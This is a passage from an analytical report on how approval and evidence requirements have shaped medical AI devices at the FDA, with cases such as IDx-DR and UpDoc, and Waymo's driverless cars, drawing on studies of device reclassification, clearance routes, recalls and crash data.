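Rule changes give more direct evidence of how companies respond. The FDA puts medical devices into three risk classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, usually have to provide clinical evidence. Class II makers usually have to show only that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and Class I makers generally just register their facilities. In a survey of mostly young companies, getting a device through the FDA cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

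Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. For each type, Rogers compared changes in patents, new companies and injuries with changes among similar devices whose class stayed the same. This removes the effect of trends that both groups shared.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
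| New companies | Up 600%, based on FDA submissions | Up 72%, based on patents |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Reported hospitalisations | Possible rise, not statistically significant | Down 61% to 71% |

The percentage increase in new companies after a move from Class III to Class II is large, but the starting number was very small. Each device type attracted about one new company per decade before the move and about seven afterwards. The estimates are based on only 12 such moves. Still, patents for these devices had not been rising faster beforehand, and Rogers found no sign that companies had shifted effort from similar devices. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

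The new work also seems to have been of reasonable quality. Patents filed after a move to Class II received two to three times as many citations as would otherwise be expected. But citations do not measure patient outcomes, so they cannot establish that the requirement had kept out better-performing devices.

The fall in hospitalisations after devices moved to Class I is more surprising. Rogers attributes much of it to lawsuits. When an injured patient sued, the maker of a Class II device could often argue that it had met the FDA's requirements. Once the device moved to Class I, the maker lost that defence and had a stronger reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greater among large companies, which have more money to lose in court. In 2015 the FDA relaxed its requirements for another group of devices, whose makers already lacked this defence, and safety did not detectably change.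 The threat of lawsuits may therefore have replaced some of the pressure from the FDA's requirements.

The FDA chose devices that it already considered lower-risk for their class, so relaxing the rules for other devices might have worse results. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tends to make reported problems more severe if the type has been on the market for less than about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is 63 years. Innovation after a move to Class II also tends to increase most for younger device types, so the moves that increase innovation most may also be the riskiest. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, by Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017), found that high-risk heart devices with shorter FDA reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events, though this correlation does not show that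 the faster reviews caused them.

### How far this applies to AI

None of these comparisons covers AI products. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* (2024) comes closer by applying Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear requirements to medical software. It reports that a lack of knowledge can keep manufacturers, especially start-ups, out of the market. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of what companies developed under different rules.

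Trial length probably affects the development of some AI systems more than others. A developer can run a new diagnostic model on ten-year-old patient records and immediately compare its predictions with what happened, which is impossible with a new drug. Showing that the model improves patients' health would still require a trial, and if the benefit takes ten years to appear, the trial will take ten years. Developers would then have the same reason as drug companies to choose problems with quick results, unless the regulator accepted a valid early measure.

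Delays may also matter more when products change quickly. In Stern's data, the first device of a type was the only one on the market for an average of 3.8 years, so a 7.2-month delay equalled about 16% of that period. If a new model replaced an AI system after 12 months, the same delay would use up 60% of its useful life. This is less of a problem when the evidence comes from an automated test that the developer can cheaply repeat on every version. If each version needs a new clinical trial, the developer may keep selling the old one. A requirement could therefore favour AI systems that developers can retest automatically, even if others would help patients more.

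An agreed test would probably help AI developers too, because any applicant can waste time if it does not know what evidence the regulator wants. But the FDA had received five applications for drug-coated stents before it published its guidance, and AI designs may change too quickly for a regulator to gain that much experience with one kind of system.

A regulator also cannot apply Rogers's thresholds of 30 and 63 years directly to AI. Those periods gave doctors and manufacturers time to discover how devices fail. People could discover faults in widely used software much sooner, but an update can introduce new ones, so experience with an old version is useful only as far as the new version behaves the same way.

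## Which medical AI has reached patients, and how much did approval rules decide it?

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised since 1995, so there is an unusually good record of which medical AI products met an evidence requirement. After an update in September 2026, the list had 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list covers fewer distinct products than that, because a new version of a device gets its own entry if it needed a new authorisation.

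The list also omits much of the AI used in health care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA regulates only some health AI as medical devices, and some software that advises clinicians is exempt. Devices that companies abandoned or never submitted are not on the list either.

### Three routes to the US market

A company can bring a medical device to the US market through 510(k) clearance, a De Novo request or premarket approval. For 510(k) clearance, it must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate, so the company must show directly that the device is safe and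 effective for its intended use. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is mainly for Class III devices and usually requires clinical trials.

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 37 were De Novo grants and 17 were premarket approvals. One De Novo device can serve as the predicate for dozens of later ones, so 510(k) clearances would outnumber De Novo grants even if both routes cost the same. The small number of De Novo grants therefore does not by itself mean that the route blocks new ideas.

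A 510(k) applicant does not always need its own clinical evidence. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, may also have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, so small risks can build up over several device generations. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI.

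### Why is most of it in radiology?

Radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations that Lee and Youn counted, or 76.5%. Radiology software is also easy to test, because a developer can run it on thousands of stored scans and compare its answers with those of experts, without waiting for new patients. The FDA's requirements may therefore have steered companies towards radiology, but these facts alone don't establish that.

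But the same stored scans make the software easier to build. Hospitals adopted a common digital format for medical images in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before most other specialties had comparable data. Reading a scan is a well-defined task, and scanner manufacturers could add AI to equipment that hospitals already bought from them. Lee and Youn offer these as plausible explanations but did not measure their effects.

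Lee and Youn's figures suggest that approval rules only partly explain which medical AI reaches patients. Among large, established manufacturers, 93% of authorisations were in radiology, compared with 72% among start-ups. After they adjusted for the period of authorisation, a start-up's device had about five times the odds of being outside radiology. All these companies dealt with the same regulator, so the difference probably has more to do with what they already sold and to whom than with the approval rules.

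Pathologists also interpret images, and experts can label those images for testing, but laboratories long kept their tissue samples on glass slides. Only nine AI devices for pathology had reached the market by the end of 2025. Six came in the last three years, after laboratories had begun to digitise slides and assemble large collections of labelled images. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that developers were waiting for data.

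Radiology's share was 36% before 2016, rose to 86% in 2020–2022 and fell to 78% in 2023–2025. The three basic routes existed throughout, so they cannot explain these changes on their own. They could have amplified a trend that began for other reasons, because every cleared radiology device became a possible predicate for later ones. Lenz, a regulatory specialist, notes in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (2025) that developers can search the FDA's list for a suitable predicate. The list has over a thousand radiology entries.

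A better way to test whether approval rules steered medical AI towards radiology would be to examine AI tools that do not need FDA authorisation. If radiology also made up three quarters of those, the rules would have had little to do with its dominance.

### Did companies choose triage to avoid stricter tests?

Relabelling may also have affected which products companies sell. A company whose program recognises signs of a stroke on a CT scan could sell it for diagnosis or for triage, which means moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. With triage, a radiologist still reads every scan, so if the program misses a stroke, the radiologist may read that scan later but should still catch the stroke.

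The FDA authorised prominent examples of both kinds of claim in 2018. In *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, Muoio contrasts Viz.ai's software, which highlights CT images that may need a doctor's attention, with IDx-DR, which makes a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Both went through the De Novo route for new types of device, even though Viz.ai's claim was more modest.

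Later triage products could use Viz.ai as a predicate, and they often need simpler tests than software that helps doctors find or diagnose disease on scans. A company selling that kind of software usually has to show that doctors read scans more accurately with it, which can require a study in which many doctors read the same cases with and without the software. For triage, a company can often test the program alone on labelled scans and measure how quickly it raises an alert. The simpler tests give companies a financial reason to choose triage.

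It is harder to show that companies chose modest claims because of the approval rules. Such claims are common, but that may simply be because hospitals want clearer images and faster stroke alerts. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that 58 of the 211 devices the FDA added to its list in July 2025 were image-processing products, the largest group. Strokes need fast treatment, so a program that reorders the queue can be useful even if nobody trusts it to make a diagnosis. Stronger evidence of relabelling would be a company selling the same algorithm for diagnosis in another country and for triage in the United States, or a company's internal records of why it chose its claim.

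### IDx-DR: a new device with a large trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose vision each year. Doctors can treat it best if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR was designed to let primary care clinics screen for it.

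A staff member takes four photographs of the patient's retinas, and an algorithm immediately checks whether they are clear enough. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for specific kinds of damage, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another trained algorithm combines their outputs into a single result. According to Retinal Physician, the doctor learns either that the patient should see an eye specialist or that the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

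Outsiders can understand this design only in part. They cannot easily follow how a neural network recognises bleeding, but each detector corresponds to a sign that eye doctors already use. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes the system less sensitive to small changes in the images and less likely to perform differently across ethnic groups. There is little sign that the FDA's requirement produced the design, since papers on the algorithm's development go back almost two decades. The developers may still have expected regulators to find it reassuring.

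IDx-DR had no predicate, so its maker needed direct evidence. The company froze the system and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff operated IDx-DR after about four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and detailed scans of the same patients' retinas, and expert graders in Wisconsin decided who had retinopathy.

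The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detected, was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly cleared, was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. In three earlier studies of different patients, eye specialists examining patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

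A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images, which would mean missing about 3 in every 100 patients with the disease. In the trial's clinics, IDx-DR missed about 13 in every 100. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a stricter comparison and partly to photographs taken by less experienced staff. If the FDA had accepted the laboratory result, doctors would have overestimated how well the system detects the disease.

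Even so, this trial was easier than the cancer studies in the previous section. The graders could decide from images whether a patient had the disease, so the trial didn't have to follow patients for years to see who lost their sight. The developers also limited it to one disease. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR flagged only five of them. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that they did not design the trial to measure this, because the benefits of early detection were well established for diabetic retinopathy but not for glaucoma and many other eye diseases. Testing a system that screened for all of them would have required enough patients with each disease, just as testing the all-weather taxi required trips in each kind of weather.

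When the FDA granted the De Novo request, it created a new class called retinal diagnostic software. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that IDx-DR could then serve as a predicate for other devices of the same type. IDx-DR's maker also benefited, obtaining 510(k) clearance for a later version in 2021 by referring back to the original trial, according to a record republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

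AEYE-DS, a competing system for diabetic retinopathy screening, evidently still needed clinical testing even though it could cite an already marketed device as a predicate. The FDA cleared it in 2022, and its 510(k) summary included clinical results of 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity from one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total.

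The new class did not lead to a rush of products either. Lee and Youn's count includes two ophthalmic devices in 2016–2019, four in 2020–2022 and another four in 2023–2025. The cost of trials may have deterred developers, but payment was probably an obstacle too. National reimbursement for IDx-DR began only in 2021, three years after its authorisation, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer has since reported more than 1,000 clinics using the system.

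### UpDoc: a new interface on an old kind of device

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. A doctor first enters a treatment plan on a website, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing or speaking into an app. A separate program applies the doctor's rules and calculates the next dose. Unless the doctor chooses otherwise, it cannot change the dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

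The company applied for 510(k) clearance on 29 September 2025, and the FDA granted it 85 days later, on 23 December. The predicate was d-Nav, a program that also calculates the next insulin dose but has patients type in their data or send it from a glucose meter. The clearance documents (FDA, 2025) place both products in a legal category called "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". The name refers to software that estimates lung function, but the category now includes several other kinds of medical calculator.

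The FDA required no clinical trial. Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies "Not applicable", and the company's summary states that "No clinical testing was performed." The application relied on software tests, cybersecurity tests and a usability study in which patients and health professionals had to show that they could carry out the most important tasks safely.

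In 2023, Stanford researchers published a randomised trial of a voice-based AI system for managing insulin. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) treats this trial as the origin of UpDoc. But the company did not need to submit a trial of the finished product, because it was asking the FDA to judge how closely UpDoc resembled d-Nav.

It is unclear which version the FDA reviewed. The company announced in June 2026 that its cleared product used language models to talk to patients, and that health systems including Cleveland Clinic and UCSF Health were beginning to use it. The FDA's documents mention a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and Innolitics could not confirm that the announcement referred to the version cleared in December. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that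 no device authorised by September 2026 used a language model. This may partly be because of how devices are labelled, since the FDA has acknowledged that it still needs a way to identify those with language models on its list.

If the two versions are the same, UpDoc needed no trial, even though it gives patients instructions about insulin, where a mistake can be dangerous within hours. IDx-DR needed a 900-person trial to recommend whether a patient should see a specialist. The difference seems to exist mainly because UpDoc's central function had a predicate. UpDoc also leaves less to the AI, because a doctor sets the rules and a fixed program calculates the dose.

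Innolitics thinks this fixed core probably allowed UpDoc to use the 510(k) route when it might otherwise have needed a De Novo request. Innolitics advises other developers who want to avoid De Novo to choose a narrow function, find a predicate early and keep language models away from final clinical decisions. This is unusually direct evidence of pressure to redesign, although Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications. The plan for future updates that the FDA approved with the device also reinforces UpDoc's choice of a fixed core, because it requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

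The company might have made that choice anyway. Doctors are unlikely to want a language model to invent insulin doses, and hospitals would worry about lawsuits. It is also unclear whether a version of UpDoc that chose doses itself would help patients more, because no published study has compared the two versions.

Although the calculation is fixed, the language model may still give it the wrong facts. If a patient says their blood sugar is 118 and the system records 180, the program could apply the doctor's rules correctly and still recommend too much insulin. The FDA's decision summary reports that users completed the usability study safely, but it gives no error rate for the conversation software. The documents therefore provide more assurance about the calculation, which resembles an older device, than about the conversation software, which is the newest part of the product.

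Broader systems are at an earlier stage. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced in November that the FDA had given breakthrough status to software that drafts radiology reports. The status offers closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not allow the company to sell the software. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices.

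### How much evidence do cleared devices have?

Medical AI devices often reach the market without a clinical trial, as UpDoc did. Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. For 323 of them (47%), the summary did not describe a study design. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial, and only three had results on patient outcomes such as survival. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Even if a device made no errors in 300 cases, that would rule out only error rates above about 1%, by the arithmetic used earlier for driverless taxis.

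De Novo devices tended to have more published evidence, though there were only 20 of them. The summaries for 73% of 510(k) devices contained no safety assessment results, compared with 45% for De Novo devices.

The FDA leaves most of an application out of its public summary, so when an entry is missing, the agency's reviewers may still have seen evidence of a test that was not made public. But according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the documents for about a quarter of AI devices explicitly stated that no clinical performance study had taken place.

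In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered clinical trials linked to each device.

| Specialty | Share of AI devices with a linked trial | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |
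| All others | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |

These figures are probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that the summaries did not mention. The gap between specialties is still large, with radiology having by far the most devices and almost the lowest share with a trial. This pattern makes more sense if radiology companies could usually get clearance with a predicate and a test on stored scans. If companies had chosen radiology because trials were easy to run there, it should have had more of them.

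The 510(k) route therefore gives a company a strong reason to make its product resemble an existing one, and much less reason to prove that the product helps patients. A company that runs a large randomised trial receives the same clearance as a competitor that runs none. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors often value a start-up by whether it has FDA clearance, and that insurers may pay for cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes. A trial can still help persuade doctors and hospitals to buy a product, but the company has to pay for the trial before knowing whether they will buy.

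Approval rules influence developers differently here than in the taxi example, where a strict test discouraged the developer from building a broad system. For most AI devices, the FDA has offered a less demanding alternative to strict testing, but only products similar enough to older ones qualify. A truly new device might face a harder approval process, as IDx-DR did, even if it performs better.

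### Do devices with less evidence fail more often?

If the 510(k) route lets through devices that work badly, some of them should later cause problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records. In a recall, the company may withdraw the product, but often it makes a repair, corrects the software or issues a new warning. The researchers found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

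Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

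*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a weaker connection between clinical studies and recalls. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The simple comparison was similar to the earlier one, with companies recalling 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the difference shrank when the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, their model predicted a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

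Hardware made a clearer difference to recall rates. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with physical equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it may explain some of the extra risk they found in devices without validation. Lin and colleagues' list of recalls includes a weak battery, a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A clinical study of the AI would probably not have prevented any of these.

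A device is also more likely to be recalled when many hospitals use it, which may help explain the high recall rate among publicly traded companies. Recalls mostly reveal products that malfunction. A program that works as its maker intended but makes no difference to patients' health may never be recalled, and only a trial that measures patient outcomes is likely to show that it has no benefit.

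## How has the need to prove safety shaped driverless cars?

A company with a new radiology program can usually get it cleared in the United States by comparing it with an older one. The first developers of driverless taxis had no earlier product for comparison, so they had to work out for themselves what evidence would be enough. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has gone furthest, with driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas that give more than half a million rides a week. It has also published long explanations of its design, which help to separate what it built to improve its cars' driving from what it built to make their safety easier to prove. Because Waymo is describing its own product, these explanations are better evidence of its reasoning than of its results.

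### How a Waymo car chooses a path

Waymo's early cars relied on many specialised programs, such as one for spotting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the current design, which has two large components for interpreting the scene. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) so that the car can react quickly. The other, a model that processes both images and language, handles rare situations, such as a vehicle on fire ahead, when the car should turn around even if the lane is clear. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

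These components exchange embeddings, lists of numbers that the network learns to use but people cannot easily read. Waymo trains the components together, so an error in the final path also leads to corrections in the earlier stages. But the model also produces some readable outputs, including the objects around the car, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate validation layer, of the kind engineers call a runtime monitor, checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any path that breaks them.

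A strictly end-to-end system is one trained network that turns raw sensor data into steering and braking, with no separate stages to check. Waymo trains the parts of its system together but keeps separate stages that can be checked.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the validation layer as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Engineers could check a short list of fixed rules by hand, but a validation layer with learned parts needs its own test evidence.

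### Which parts are there for the sake of proof?

| Part of the design | Waymo's reasons | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training through embeddings | Passes more information between components | Performance |
| Fewer, larger models | Learn more from data and are easier to maintain | Performance |
| Cameras, lidar and radar together | Each works where another fails, as radar does in fog | Performance |
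| Detailed maps | Speed up validation in a new city and help in poor visibility | Both |
| Readable objects and road layout | Allow checks while driving, realistic simulation and better training feedback | Both |
| Separate validation layer | Makes up for the difficulty of understanding the main model's decisions | Mainly validation |

Waymo does not identify any part of its system that makes the cars drive worse but makes their safety easier to prove. Even the validation layer should improve driving if it blocks dangerous paths. The readable outputs also help with training, so Waymo might have kept them without any requirement to prove safety. The need for proof may instead slow Waymo's expansion and limit its operating domain, the conditions in which the cars are meant to work. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

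### The dispute over end-to-end systems

Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are betting more heavily on end-to-end learning. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried it and found that purely end-to-end systems fell short of the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. This could mean that the systems drove worse, or that they drove well but Waymo could not gather enough evidence to trust them. Only in the second case would an evidence requirement have held back a good design. Thirumalai's remark that even the best AI models still hallucinate suggests that Waymo was worried about performance as well as evidence, but Axios reports no test results showing how much each mattered.

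The rivals reply that splitting the task into stages also has drawbacks. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in a 2025 talk at the computer-vision conference ICCV that information gets lost between stages. A planner that receives only a list of objects may be unable to distinguish birds about to cross the road from birds just standing beside it. Elluswamy added that an end-to-end network can still produce outputs that engineers can inspect, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Waabi calls its own system both end-to-end and verifiable. Wayve argues that a system that learns from data can move to a new city without detailed maps.

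The two sides are therefore closer than their labels suggest. The usefulness of readable outputs as safety evidence depends largely on whether they affect how the car drives. In Waymo's design, the validation layer can stop the car from following a path. If a network displays a map of its surroundings but doesn't use that map to choose its path, the map may look right even when the decision is wrong.

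Crash records will not easily settle the dispute either. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so if its cars crashed more often than Waymo's, the cause might be its sensors rather than its end-to-end network. A fair test would run both designs with the same sensors on the same scenarios.

Waymo could be right about the risks, but it also has a commercial interest in which standards regulators adopt. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants favor its greatest advantage, its years of testing and driving data. One of Waymo's ten lessons is that nothing can replace miles driven without a human in the car. If a regulator made those miles a condition of approval, a newcomer could not collect the required evidence without already having permission to drive.

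### Designs built around rules

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, calls its approach, which is close to Waymo's, "Verifiable AI". Its learned models choose how to drive within fixed rules the company calls invariants, such as yielding to emergency vehicles. Engineers can test whether the truck obeys each rule without understanding everything the learned models do.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, went further and tried to define safe driving mathematically. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that proving a very low death rate by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that developers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. They proposed rules that a car can check at every moment. For a car following another in the same lane,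 the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its hardest, B, while the following car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 60 metres. If the following car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, the distance rises to about 103 metres.

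This is the clearest example in the industry of a system redesigned so that its safety could be proved, because the Mobileye researchers began with the cost of testing and worked back to a design. The proof shows only that a car which keeps its distance will not hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions about braking hold and the sensors have measured the distance and speeds correctly. Developers still need statistical tests of the sensors. The rule may also make a car leave larger gaps than necessary, which would reduce performance, though the loss would be modest if the rule prevents crashes.

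### What Waymo accepts as evidence

Waymo could not wait for crash statistics before it removed its drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that the company's cars had not yet driven far enough for serious crash counts to give more than rough limits on the risk, so Waymo also used simulations and staged tests on closed courses.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests its driving software in simulation. Engineers collect scenarios that could lead to a crash in a particular operating domain and run the candidate software through each one. They record collisions and the risk of serious injury, then compare the combined results with a target set in advance. One benchmark is a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a harder standard than the average driver.

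Simulation makes rare events much easier to study, since a computer can repeat a near-collision thousands of times. But it cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to include.

Waymo now applies twelve criteria before launching a major software update, a new service area or a new type of vehicle, according to its paper *Safe to Deploy*. The criteria cover performance, known risks and the company's ability to detect new risks after release, and internal safety committees oversee the decision. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) commits the company to delaying any step until it has established that it is ready. Waymo imposes this evidence requirement on itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often it has delayed a launch.

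### The crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to check some of the company's predictions. Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
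| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Statistically, Waymo's true average over this distance could plausibly be as high as nearly 9 crashes, but even then its rate would be 85% below the human one.

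For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal government, regardless of who caused them. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the injury figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

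The comparison has several weaknesses. It does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and neither side's data include much driving in snow. The human benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones, so it shows that Waymo is safer than typical driving, not that it is safer than a careful person in a new car. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a system that no longer exists drove many of the miles. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a useful comparison of deaths alone.

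*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require an estimate of mileage. Its results are broadly consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections fell most. In Waymo's latest figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were 48% below it.

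A design with many checks performs well on city streets, which suggests that making a system easier to check need not make it worse. But no end-to-end rival has a comparable record, so nobody can say whether a different design would have done better.

### Why did freeways take so long?

By 2013, Waymo's cars could drive on freeways with an employee supervising, but members of the public could not take driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Avoiding freeways made passengers' trips longer. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla with a person at the wheel took the freeway and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo on ordinary streets took nearly 55. Waymo therefore had a strong commercial reason to open freeways sooner.

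Having few pedestrians, cyclists or complicated junctions makes freeways look easy for driverless cars, but it also makes testing there slow. Critical events happen less often on freeways, so Waymo gets fewer chances to see how its system handles them, according to Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineer cited in CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway*. Waymo relied partly on simulation and closed courses to make up for this.

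Higher speeds also raise the standard. A car at 65 miles per hour has 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 30, and stopping when the software can't handle a situation may be safe on a quiet street but may cause a crash in a freeway lane. A regulator or developer that cares about total harm should therefore tolerate fewer failures per mile on freeways, and demonstrating that lower failure rate takes even more testing.

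Waymo's cars still sometimes drove badly after the service opened, so proving safety was not the only obstacle. In *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Parks counts 13 incidents in which cars entered closed construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway rides on 19 May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software change. The company told the federal safety agency that the software had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*.

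Waymo began restoring freeway service in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction area, near Burlingame, California, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, though it continues to test there with specialists at the wheel. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) described the cars as still off the highways on 30 November.

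Engineering difficulty contributed to the delay, probably substantially. Rare situations added to the difficulty, because a company whose cars seldom meet a certain kind of road closure may not discover that they mishandle it. Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests before the launch, but its readiness process still approved a system with this fault. A stricter requirement would have held that system back.

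The fault also shows a limit of runtime monitors. If neither the main model nor the monitor detects that a lane is closed, the monitor has no basis for rejecting a path that leads into it. A readable list of detected objects would at least help engineers determine afterwards whether the car had failed to detect the cones or had detected them and kept going.

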